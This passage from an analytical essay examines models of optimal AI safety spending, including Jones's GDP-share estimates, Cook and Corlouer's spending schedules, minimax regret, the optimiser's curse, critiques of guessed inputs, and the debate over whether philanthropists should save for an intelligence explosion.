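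No society could follow this procedure, because it would have to know which draw it was in before deciding how much to spend. His table of results shows how much difference this makes. (The calculations that follow are not in his paper.)

Suppose a planner thinks the risk without mitigation is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, and the other inputs are at their baseline values. The planner has to choose one level of spending for both cases. In Jones's formula, the remaining risk is proportional to the risk without mitigation, so the expected risk at any level of spending is the same as if the unmitigated risk were certainly 1 percent, its baseline value. The planner should therefore spend the baseline 15.8 percent of GDP. This is over a third more than 11.6 percent, the average of the best spending in each case (nothing if the risk is zero and 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent). The average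 is too low because raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent raises the best spending by less than half.

Averaging can also give too high an answer. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the risk is 0.5 percent, and otherwise no risk. The separate answers are to spend 8.3 percent of GDP and to spend nothing, so their average is 0.4 × 8.3, or 3.3 percent. But the expected risk is only 0.2 percent, which is below the 0.24 percent at which any spending becomes worthwhile, so the planner should spend nothing. All of these figures use Jones's original equation. If the society is charged for all ten years of spending, the same answers apply to risks ten times as large.

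One can also solve the equation once for a planner who considers all of Jones's ranges, by averaging the benefit of a further dollar over them. This planner should spend about 10.6 percent of GDP, compared with the 8.1 percent that Jones reports.

Climate economists had already noticed the problem with averaging the separate runs. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, describe the method as essentially an averaged sensitivity analysis, because each run assumes all uncertainty is resolved before the first period. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), a review of the field, the method may help in some cases but can also give very biased solutions.

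The share of draws with zero spending is still useful. If Jones's ranges and equation are right, a society that spends anything has a one-in-three chance of finding out later that it should have spent nothing.

His results also depend heavily on the ranges, and running ten million draws doesn't make those ranges more accurate. When he raised the upper limit on unmitigated risk from 2 to 10 percent, the average answer rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of draws with no spending fell to 12.8 percent. Keeping the original range but counting a future population the size of today's gave an average of 18.4 percent.

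### What better timelines would be worth

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) calculated what a funder gains by changing her mind about when AGI will arrive. He compared short timelines (median 2027) with the Metaculus forecast of the time (median 2039). For each change of belief, he found the best spending schedule under the old belief and under the new one, and scored both by the new belief.

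In the main model, a funder who went from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other, and followed the new schedule, raised the discounted chance of success by 20 or 35 percent, depending on the direction of the change. In the alternative model, where the funder builds up capacity instead of money, the gains were 18 and 45 percent. These figures are for a problem of medium difficulty. The gains were largest for a hard problem and smallest for an easy one, probably because a funder with an easy problem does well on almost any schedule.

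The post contradicts itself on which mistake is worse. Its summary gives the larger gain, 40 percent, for a funder who wrongly expected medium timelines, but its list of results gives that gain for one who wrongly expected short timelines. Cook was also less confident in these results than in his earlier ones on spending.

If the funder's credence in short timelines changed by less than ten percentage points, switching schedules gained her little or nothing. Even a change from 40 to 60 percent made very little difference.

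The two-period example shows why. With η = 0.3, a funder who gives early AGI a 50 percent chance spends 69 of her 100 units in the first period. If the chance is really 60 percent, she should spend 76, but spending 69 lowers her chance of success by only 0.2 percent. If she plans for a 20 percent chance and the truth is 80 percent, she spends 54 units when she should spend 89, which lowers her chance of success by nearly 7 percent. Near the best plan, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error six times as large causes a loss about thirty times as large.

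A wrong input can therefore change the recommended rate a lot without doing much harm. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule was usually only 5 to 15 percent better than spending only what the capital earns each year. A funder who follows that rule does not need to know most of the 40 inputs.

Cook's gains apply to a funder who has already changed her mind about timelines. Before paying for research on timelines, a funder also has to consider how likely the research is to change her mind. Suppose she gives short timelines a 10 percent chance, and the research would establish for certain which forecast is right. She has one chance in ten of gaining about 40 percent and nine chances in ten of gaining almost nothing, so the research is worth at most about 4 percent. Real research would leave some doubt, so it would be worth less.

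Information is worth even less if every plausible answer would lead to the same action. Cook noted that in 2022 the community was spending less than the model recommended even for medium timelines. A donor who could only raise total spending slightly therefore had a reason to do so whichever forecast she believed.

### Regret when nobody can supply probabilities

Both simulations need a probability for every possible value of every input, but **minimax regret** needs no probabilities. A plan's regret in a given situation is how much worse it does than the best plan for that situation. The decision-maker finds each plan's largest regret across all the situations she considers possible, then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

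Suppose the two-period funder thinks the chance of early AGI is either 20 or 80 percent, but refuses to say which is more likely. The best first-period spending is 54 units in one case and 89 in the other. Spending 54 loses nearly 7 percent if it is the wrong choice, and spending 89 loses 7.5 percent. Spending 73 loses a little under 2 percent in either case, which is the smallest worst-case loss she can get.

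Gan applied the criterion to 13 possibilities for how safety research works. They differ in how productive the research is, whether old knowledge still helps with stronger models, whether the research benefits from growing compute, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. In some of them, safety work also makes AI more capable, which he calls spillover. A regulator has to set the shares of compute for capability research, safety and customers before learning which possibility is true. Gan compared 11,804 ways of dividing the compute and required the chosen one to satisfy the limits on lost services and delay under all 13 possibilities.

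If customers can use all the compute freed up after the takeoff, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret gives 50 percent of compute to capability research and 14.5 percent to safety. The table shows the rule's regret in six of the 13 cases, in percentage points of the chance of catastrophe.

| How safety research works | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance under the fixed rule | Regret |
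|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Danger continues at its full rate after the takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| The same, and safety work benefits from growing compute | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

The productivity of safety research greatly changes the danger but has almost no effect on the best rule, because the regulator should use up the permitted loss of services on safety whether the research works well or badly. Spillover does change the best rule. It makes capability arrive sooner, so customers lose less for a given amount of safety compute, and a regulator who knew this could require more safety within the same permitted loss. Learning whether spillover exists would cut the worst regret from 5.9 points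 to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9.

Without spillover, the chosen rule's regret never exceeded 0.28 points in any version Gan tested at the baseline inputs, whatever the limit on lost services. When he also varied other inputs, it never exceeded 1.13 points.

Regret can be zero even when catastrophe is nearly certain. In the fourth row, the regulator has made the best possible choice, and the chance of catastrophe is still 99.25 percent. Regret in percentage points also tends to be small wherever the danger is overwhelming, because no rule can then change the probability by much.

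The criterion replaces a guess about probabilities with a guess about which situations to include. If Gan had left out spillover, uncertainty about safety research would have looked almost harmless. Climate researchers also have to choose which situations to include. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) covers uncertainty about both the climate model and the discount rate. Its analysis favours a fairly low discount rate of 2 percent, but that result depends on the range of rates considered.

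### A similar question with different equations

None of these tests measures the effect of an assumption that has no input. Dickens's 2021 model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, addresses nearly the same question as Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model. Its recommended spending rate never exceeds 5 percent of capital a year, even with a median arrival date only ten years away, whereas Cook and Corlouer recommend 25 to 35 percent with a median eight years away.

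One reason is that the models treat unspent money differently. In Dickens's model, if humanity survives, the funder receives a benefit equal to the logarithm of her remaining capital. That logarithm falls without limit as the capital approaches zero, so spending everything is never optimal, whatever the inputs. In his earlier draft, where leftover money had no value, the funder sometimes spent 100 percent of the budget. Leftover money also has no value in the 2022 model, and none of its roughly 40 inputs can change that. Drawing those inputs at random therefore can't show how much this assumption contributes to the high rates.

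Dickens's equations also differ in assuming that the funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so there is no returns exponent to guess. His model needs only six inputs, including the median amount of research that safety will require.

Some changes to the equations matter little. When a reader asked how the results would apply to workers instead of money, Dickens supposed that the field had 1 percent of the labour it needed, that training and recruitment could expand its workforce by 20 percent a year, and that the median arrival date was 2050. In the model's plan, everyone worked on training and recruitment until 2050, and then about 30 percent of each decade's labour went into research. The program treated workers as used up once they had done research, so he changed a line to let them keep working. The new plan was almost the same up to 2080, though he was not sure he had modelled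 the change correctly.

### Funders who respond to each other

Both models also assume one funder who controls all the money. Philip Trammell, an economist who studied patient philanthropy, thought the 2022 model was broadly on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it has to consider how the other funders will respond. That makes the problem a game, which quickly gets too hard to solve as the modeller adds realistic detail. Trammell's own work on spending over time used a simple game, which partly explains why he reached different conclusions.

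A single-funder model can miss how funders respond to each other's spending, as the two-period example shows. Suppose two funders have 50 units each, and progress in each period depends on their total spending, with η = 0.3. The impatient funder gives early AGI a 50 percent chance and wants them to spend a total of 69 units in the first period. The patient funder gives it a 20 percent chance and wants them to spend 54. The impatient funder spends all 50 of her units in the first period, so the patient one adds only the 4 needed to reach 54. If the impatient funder became even more convinced that AGI is near, first-period spending would stay the same, because she has no money left to spend.

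Cook replied that the project had begun with funding to prevent extreme suffering caused by AI, a small field with essentially one large funder. He agreed that the assumption of a single funder fits work on existential risk less well, but still thought it was good enough, because the community's members share a goal and because he doubted that their spending changed the behaviour of AI companies much. Trammell accepted that the simplification might be close enough to the truth.

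### Exponents and the unit of money

Trammell also found a mistake in the equations. The value of spending after the fire alarm, compared with spending before it, depended on whether the program counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars.

Cook had given research an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, intending to make money spent after the alarm less useful. The table shows what these exponents imply for spending $400 million a year.

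| Unit of money | Research per year before the alarm | Research per year after the alarm | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 381 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| Millions of dollars | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

Late money is almost useless if the modeller measures spending in dollars, but more useful than early money if she measures it in billions of dollars. Yearly spending in billions is 0.4, and raising a number below 1 to a smaller power gives a larger result.

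Cook answered that the main results leave out spending after the alarm, and that the program counts money in millions, where the exponents at least work in the intended direction. For a future version, he proposed using the same exponent before and after the alarm, with a multiplier k for late spending, so that late money is k times as productive as early money whatever unit is used. Trammell, who had only skimmed the work, thought its mistakes were large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable, and advised anyone building on the model to check the details very carefully.

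The choice of monetary unit also affects the main results. The slope of the S-curve determines how much one more unit of preparedness helps, and the size of that unit depends on the unit of money. For a funder who buys only research, counting in thousands of dollars instead of millions multiplies each year's progress by 1,000^0.3, or about 8, so the user would have to divide the slope by 8 to describe the same problem. Readers therefore need to know that the program counts in millions to interpret a slope of 0.10.

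The test of the returns exponents is hard to interpret because raising an exponent η without adjusting the S-curve also makes the problem easier. With money in millions, $100 million a year buys four times as much research at an exponent of 0.45 as at 0.15. That, rather than milder diminishing returns, could explain why Cook and Corlouer found that faster spending is better at higher exponents. In the two-period example, which doesn't have this flaw, a higher exponent could favor either faster or slower spending.

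A modeller can separate the two effects by measuring spending relative to a reference level x₀, such as this year's budget:

progress = A · (x / x₀)^η

A is the progress that the reference budget buys, and η affects progress only when spending differs from that budget. If $100 million buys 4 units of progress, then $200 million buys 4.4, 4.9 or 5.5 units when the exponent η is 0.15, 0.3 or 0.45. Changing the unit of money doesn't affect these results. The expert has to answer two questions instead of one: how much progress today's budget buys, and how much more a doubled budget would buy.

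Dickens's model has a similar problem, at least as he describes it. It values extinction at zero and survival at the logarithm of the leftover capital. For $1 billion, the logarithm is 20.7 if the program counts in dollars and 6.9 if it counts in millions. Giving up half the money lowers it by 0.69 either way. The funder would therefore give up half her money for about a 3.5 percent increase in the chance of survival if she counts in dollars, but would require about an 11 percent increase if she counts in millions.

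### The optimiser's curse

Even if a model's equations are right and its guesses are unbiased, the option it ranks first will probably be worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain that an option often ranks first partly because its estimate happens to be too high. In their example, reproduced in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the expected disappointment is about 1.5.

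The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because luck then has less influence on which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler found an error in their simulation and replaced several of the paper's figures in a 2007 correction, but this pattern still held.

The three options in this illustration are equally good, so the chooser loses nothing by picking the wrong one, but she overestimates how much she gained by choosing. For a safety funder, this affects claims such as that the best schedule does 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the investment returns. The program found that schedule by searching through many others under guessed inputs, so the true advantage is probably smaller. Errors that raise or lower every schedule's score equally don't contribute to the curse, but a mistaken growth rate could, because it favours saving over spending.

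Cook also tried letting the rate in his simulation change three times, in 2027, 2032 and 2037, and warned readers not to take the result too seriously. This exposes the simulation to the curse in another way, because with few draws and four rates to adjust, the program can find a schedule that happens to suit those draws. Scoring the chosen schedule on fresh draws would show how much of its advantage was due to this luck. It wouldn't show errors in the guesses, because the fresh draws come from the same distributions.

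A funder can correct for the curse by making one more guess, about how much the schedules really differ. Suppose she thinks the true differences between schedules are about as large as the errors in the estimates, and both follow bell curves. Her best estimate for any schedule is then halfway between its calculated score and the average score, so a schedule that appears 15 percent better than average is probably about 7.5 percent better.

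## Whether recommendations built on guesses deserve belief

### Pindyck's case against climate models

Climate economists have argued for more than a decade over whether a model with guessed inputs is better than no model. Their integrated assessment models link greenhouse gas emissions to warming, and warming to economic losses. Governments use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, concluded in a 2013 article that policymakers can learn "very little" from the models.

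Part of his complaint was that modellers can choose some inputs almost freely. In 2010 the US government put the social cost of carbon at $5 a ton with a discount rate of 5 percent, $21 with 3 percent and $35 with 2.5 percent. Economists disagree about how to discount harm to future generations, partly for ethical reasons, so a modeller can make the answer several times larger or smaller without contradicting any data.

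He also objected to the equations that turn warming into lost income. Modellers pick a simple curve and fit it to estimates for mild warming, which are a poor guide to severe warming. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, compared two such curves in 2012. At 2.5 degrees of warming, both give a loss of between 1 and 2 percent of world output. At 6 degrees, one gives a loss of 8 percent and the other 50 percent.

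Some economists proposed assigning probability distributions to the uncertain inputs and running the models many times. Pindyck replied in 2017 that this would achieve nothing, because nobody knows the right distributions either. He thought the equations made guesses look like scientific results and could fool policymakers. The same objection applies to Cook's simulation and to Jones's ten million draws.

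Two replies appeared alongside his 2017 article. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, economists who had worked in the US government, stressed that agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of climate rules and so need some value for climate damage. They wanted better models and regular updates. John Weyant, who had spent decades comparing such models at Stanford, defended the models mainly as a way to understand how the parts of the problem interact.

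The US agency that sets fuel economy standards had counted no benefit from lower carbon emissions because it thought the value too uncertain. In 2007, an appeals court ruled that the value was uncertain but certainly not zero.

Pindyck also relied on guesses for his alternative estimate of the social cost of carbon, published in 2019. He asked experts how likely very large economic losses were and what emission cuts would be needed to prevent them. Their answers implied a cost of $200 a ton or more, or $80 to $100 after he trimmed outliers and kept only the more confident respondents. He was evidently willing to use expert opinion as long as it was openly presented as such.

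His criticism is harder to answer for AI safety than for climate. Physicists can at least measure how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but nobody has measured any link between safety spending and the risk from AI.

### Extinction probabilities and government policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar case about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They go through the usual ways of arriving at a trustworthy probability and argue that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

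An insurer can price a driver's risk of an accident because it has records of many similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people can't agree on which past events are similar. Someone who looks at species that humans wiped out will get a very different number from someone who looks at earlier technological revolutions. This objection is stronger for some inputs of a funding model than for others. Modellers can estimate capital growth from past data, and they can at least compare the returns exponent with related measurements, such as the patent figures from US firms. They have no past data or related measurements for the difficulty of the safety problem.

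Theory can sometimes be used to estimate a probability when there are no past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact without having seen one, because they know roughly how many asteroids of each size there are and how they move. Extinction from AI depends on what companies, governments and AI systems will do, and no theory predicts that. Breaking the event into steps doesn't supply a theory, since very different guesses about the steps can give the same overall probability.

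That leaves the judgment of forecasters, whose short-run accuracy has shown no clear link to their views of long-run risk. Forecasts of rare events are also very hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of many possible disasters whose true probability is 0.1 percent. It would take about 300 of these questions, all resolving without a disaster, to reject her forecasts at the usual 5 percent significance level. Yet a tenfold error in the risk can change the recommended spending in Jones's model from zero to a large share of GDP.

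Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They add that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That argument counts against a proposal to spend several percent of GDP, but much less against a philanthropist, who spends her own money.

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) argues that people who oppose using these estimates in policy misunderstand Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians treat a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something, so they can assign one to an event that has never happened. This is a good defence of stating such probabilities but a weaker defence of asking other people to act on them. When evidence is scarce, two careful Bayesians who start from different beliefs can put the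 same risk at 0.01 percent and 50 percent.

Englander, a reader who accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, raised a better objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had also claimed that restrictive policies would probably increase the risk, and he asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their test, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, has a similar weakness. It excludes policies that are worthwhile only if the risk is large, and rejecting those policies also relies on a guess about the size of the risk.

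### Choosing a rate without stating a guess

A funder can't avoid choosing a spending rate, because spending nothing is also a rate. Suppose she refuses to guess when AGI will arrive and splits her money evenly between the two periods of the earlier example. An even split is the best plan only if the chance of early AGI is 4 percent when η = 0.1, 11 percent when η = 0.3, or 22 percent when η = 0.6. She is acting as if she believed one of these combinations, though she may not believe any of them.

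Writing the guesses down lets other people find mistakes, such as those in Jones's and Sempere's calculations. If a funder feels that 5 percent a year is about right without writing down a calculation, nobody can check whether the funder is making equally large mistakes.

A model can also test an intuition. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses one to test its author's intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending. He found the intuition hard to trust because investment growth and the changing value of later work complicate the choice, but the model supported it.

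A model's result can conflict with intuition. In the capacity model that Cook and Corlouer used alongside their main one, the period of most intense work always begins after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. One reader found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model. The result makes sense if the community's capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI's arrival falls, because each year of waiting then gains more than it loses. A reader who still finds the result absurd therefore knows which assumption to question, which she would not learn from a funder's hunch.

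Cook and Corlouer also let users replace any input they reject. This partly answers the objection that the inputs are arbitrary, but only for inputs users have an opinion about, such as AGI's arrival date. It doesn't help a user who rejects the equations.

### What Jones claims for his numbers

The abstract of Jones's 2025 paper compares experts' estimates of AI risk with the risk from Covid-19, and cautiously suggests that a comparable investment "could be worthwhile". Stanford GSB (2024) reported his warning that the results of his previous AI models were neither predictive nor prescriptive. He said he meant them to help people think.

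He sounded surer in an interview with Gilson (2026), where he said he couldn't give the exact number but that the right one is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The article puts optimal spending at 1 percent of US GDP or more, at least $310 billion a year, but also mentions the simulations in which the optimal amount was zero.

Saying that society should spend more than it does now is a much weaker claim than saying it should spend 1 percent of GDP. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Another billion dollars is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than about one in 3.4 million. At Jones's baseline inputs, the first billion lowers it by only one in 8 million, so even that billion isn't worth spending. With Cook and Corlouer's far more optimistic inputs, it easily is. (The comparison is an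 illustration and appears in neither paper.)

Someone can support more spending without knowing the right amount if she believes the next billion meets a low threshold. Pindyck could fairly object that nobody can tell a one-in-a-million effect from a one-in-ten-million effect. She also has to believe that the money helps at all, because safety work could make things worse by speeding up AI capabilities, the spillover that Gan worried about.

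The caution is easily lost when other people repeat the result. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Jones's paper, with some help from AI, in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, so the title means a shortfall of more than a thousandfold. The post gives Jones's conclusion as 1 to 8 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but if 1 percent is $290 billion, 8 percent is $2.3 trillion.

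### Saving for an intelligence explosion

In the summer of 2026, donors began arguing about whether to hold their money until an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, two of its senior researchers, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, discuss early-stage work. Their conversation sets out a case for spending most philanthropic money during the explosion instead of before it.

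The case starts from the claim that a donor who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously should expect returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times her money, because the market has not priced it in. AGI also need not be a deadline for giving. Organisations now struggle to hire enough good people, but during the explosion they could pay for AI systems to do the work. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find bargains, such as funding AI systems to speed up research on biodefence, information security and how AI systems work internally.

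Forethought lists several weaknesses in this case. New donors could crowd out the savings, and a saver's values could drift unless she binds herself, for instance by handing the money to an independent foundation. The case is also much weaker for small donors. MacAskill worries that it fails altogether if learning to run large-scale philanthropy takes a series of real-world trials that AI thinking cannot shorten.

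In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a rebuttal published on Manifund's blog in August 2026, Carol N says MacAskill suggested in an unpublished draft that a large donor might give 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N and her colleagues would raise that to 30 to 50 percent. Ignoring investment growth, 5 percent over that period is about 1.5 percent of capital a year, less than any of the nine rates in the 2022 model. Their range is about 10 to 18 percent a year, close to the 8 to 18 percent in that model for a 2040 median.

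Carol N's main argument is that future donors already hold AI shares. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the relevant funding. If the donor waits until that billion has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1 percent of the total. Carol N assumes for simplicity that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding.

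She also fears that anyone who holds back hundreds of billions of dollars to hand to AI systems later is already letting AI take over. Giving now helps start organisations that take years to mature, and it lets donors learn what works. Some grantmakers seem to agree. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* reports that a few are spending more this year so that the jump to much larger sums will be less abrupt.

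Carol N cites the $20 billion she expects campaigns to spend on the 2026 US election as evidence that donors can already place large sums. This is a weaker example by her own rule, because a donor who added $1 billion would supply only about 5 percent of the total.

The two sides disagree mainly about what money will buy later, which the power formula makes easier to see. Suppose other donors give $1 billion this year and F billion in a later year, and that a dollar then buys c times as much research. Saving $1 billion until it becomes $10 billion does as much good as giving it now if

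c^η · ((F + 10)^η − F^η) = 2^η − 1

The table shows how many times cheaper research must become for saving to break even. (These figures come from the formula, not from either side.)

| Other donors' giving in the later year | η = 0.3 | η = 0.45 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, as Carol N supposes | 2,000 times | 18 times | 1.7 times |
| $100 billion | 10 times | 1.1 times | Saving is better even at today's cost |

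The estimate of a trillion dollars a year may be too high, because it assumes that donors are waiting to give $100 billion a year at today's share prices. At that rate, the entire pledge of Anthropic's seven co-founders would last about a year. But the table also assumes that the saved money arrives in time. If there is a 50 percent chance that it arrives too late to matter, the cost of research must fall by another factor of ten when η is 0.3, and by another factor of three when η is 0.6.

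Carol N's rule that impact depends on a donor's share implies an exponent near zero. MacAskill's expectation that AI workers will remove the hiring bottleneck implies a much higher one during the explosion. Pindyck could use this table against the modellers, since moving one guessed exponent from 0.3 to 0.6 changes the answer from 2,000 to 1.7. A modeller could reply that the formula reveals a disagreement about diminishing returns that two well-informed sides had left unstated while arguing about shares and bottlenecks.

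Better estimates would not settle every question about when to spend. In the comments, Carol N explains that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them matters more to him than preventing extinction. That makes it more attractive to wait until it is clearer how to do so. Another commenter quotes the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls the case for saving "bonkers". He expects that by the time the savings would be spent, people will either have lost already or have plenty of money and few chances left to use it well.

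### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Forethought's January 2026 research note put numbers on part of this question by comparing the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. It defines the value of preventing an AI takeover as the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. People who argue that short timelines offer the most leverage often consider only the reduction in risk.

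The note's two authors, listed in its table as Mia and Will, estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on the earlier steps having gone well.

| Probability of | Mia: 2027 | Mia: 2035 | Mia: 2045 | Will: 2027 | Will: 2035 | Will: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
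| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Multiplying Mia's figures for 2045 actually gives 0.16, not 0.14. This doesn't change the ranking.

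Mia's values are three to five times Will's, but both rank 2035 highest. Mia estimates that the future is worth 29 percent more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and Will estimates 54 percent more. If a funder thinks the two dates are equally likely, she should therefore prepare for 2027 only if she can reduce takeover risk by at least that much more than she could for 2035. If she thinks 2027 is twice as likely, the higher probability outweighs either difference.

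The agreement between the two is fragile. Mia calls her 65 percent estimate for good enough values in 2035 an illegible guess, and lowering it to 50 percent would eliminate her advantage for 2035. Both authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. They initially expected longer timelines to come out best, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much more likely China would be to dominate in a later race.

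Forethought concludes that people who can start direct work immediately should probably focus on short timelines, and funders on dates closer to 2035. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, it tentatively favours 2045. The calculation supports only part of this advice, because the note doesn't estimate how much takeover risk a funder could remove in each scenario. Funders and researchers are supposed to differ on that half of the calculation.

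### A direction, a range or an exact rate

A modeller can justify telling a funder to spend faster only if that advice holds across the plausible inputs and in models with different equations. In 2022, the recommended spending rate was higher than the community's in all nine of Cook and Corlouer's cases, and also in Dickens's model if AGI was likely within a decade. With a median AGI date around 2050, however, the recommended rate was not clearly higher than the community's in either Dickens's model or Cook and Corlouer's capacity model. The advice to spend faster was therefore well supported for people with short timelines but doubtful for everyone else.

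The direction of the advice also depends on how fast the funder is already spending. For the whole field in 2026, that rate depended on how much of the new AI fortunes would go to safety. This gap in knowledge is unusual because donors could fill much of it by reporting how much they have set aside for AI safety. Those reports would improve the advice more than another survey about AGI.

Recommending a range, such as 10 to 20 percent a year, requires input intervals that contain the truth about as often as claimed. In Sempere's grant experiment, the 90 percent intervals contained the truth at most 79 percent of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, those intervals should have been at least 1.3 times as wide. The modeller also needs to allow for inputs that go wrong together, as starting money and capital growth did when FTX collapsed.

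Even an interval that fairly reflects uncertainty about the inputs assumes that one set of equations is right. Cook's simulation favoured slower spending than the main model partly because it allowed only simpler plans. A range that ignores such differences between models will be too narrow, however many draws the computer makes.

To find the exact rate, someone would have to measure how much more safety progress a larger budget produces, in units that mean the same thing from year to year. Funders would also have to agree on what leftover money is worth, which is partly a question of values. No one has this evidence. But a funder whose rate is slightly off the best one loses little, so she rarely needs the exact figure.

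### Reporting the guesses

A modeller can make guessed inputs much less misleading by recording the source and date of each. "AGI by 2042" means little unless the reader knows who gave that estimate, when, and for which milestone. Recording when an estimate was made also helps readers judge when it needs updating. For example, readers who knew that Cook had used wealth estimates from October 2022 could tell in November that those estimates needed replacing.

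Publishing the value at which the advice changes also helps. In the two-period example, that value is a one-in-three chance of early AGI, above which the funder should spend more than 60 units in the first period. A reader can use that rule without settling on an exact probability, because she only has to decide whether the chance is above or below one in three. Where the threshold depends on another guessed input, as in the argument over saving, a small table can show how the threshold changes with that input.

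Breaking a guess into parts lets readers check it. Mia gives China a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage if automation comes in 2045. If China does gain one, she puts the chance of extreme power concentration at 50 percent. She gives the United States a 35 percent chance of gaining the advantage, and a 7 percent chance of a coup if it does. These estimates imply a 73 percent chance of avoiding extreme concentration, close to the 75 percent she used.

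Modellers should write down the result they expect before running the model and report that prediction afterwards, as Forethought did. Pindyck worried that a modeller can adjust the inputs until the model gives the answer she wants. Recording a prediction doesn't prevent this, but a result that surprised the modeller is less likely to be one she arranged.

Stating a guess to more digits doesn't make it more accurate. Will's table, for example, gives an 80.1 percent chance of avoiding extreme power concentration. If all eight of his figures for 2027 and 2035 are rounded to the nearest five percentage points, the future is still worth 54 percent more in 2035 than in 2027.

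Averages need more explanation when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimates a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but argues that such single figures mislead and that readers should see the whole distribution. This is good advice for reporting, but a funder can't just replace the mean with the median. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 5 percent. Her expected losses depend on the mean, and nearly all of the mean comes from the less likely 50 percent case.

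Anyone who quotes Jones's headline average of 8.1 percent of GDP should include alongside it the most important qualification, that the best level of spending was zero in a third of his draws.
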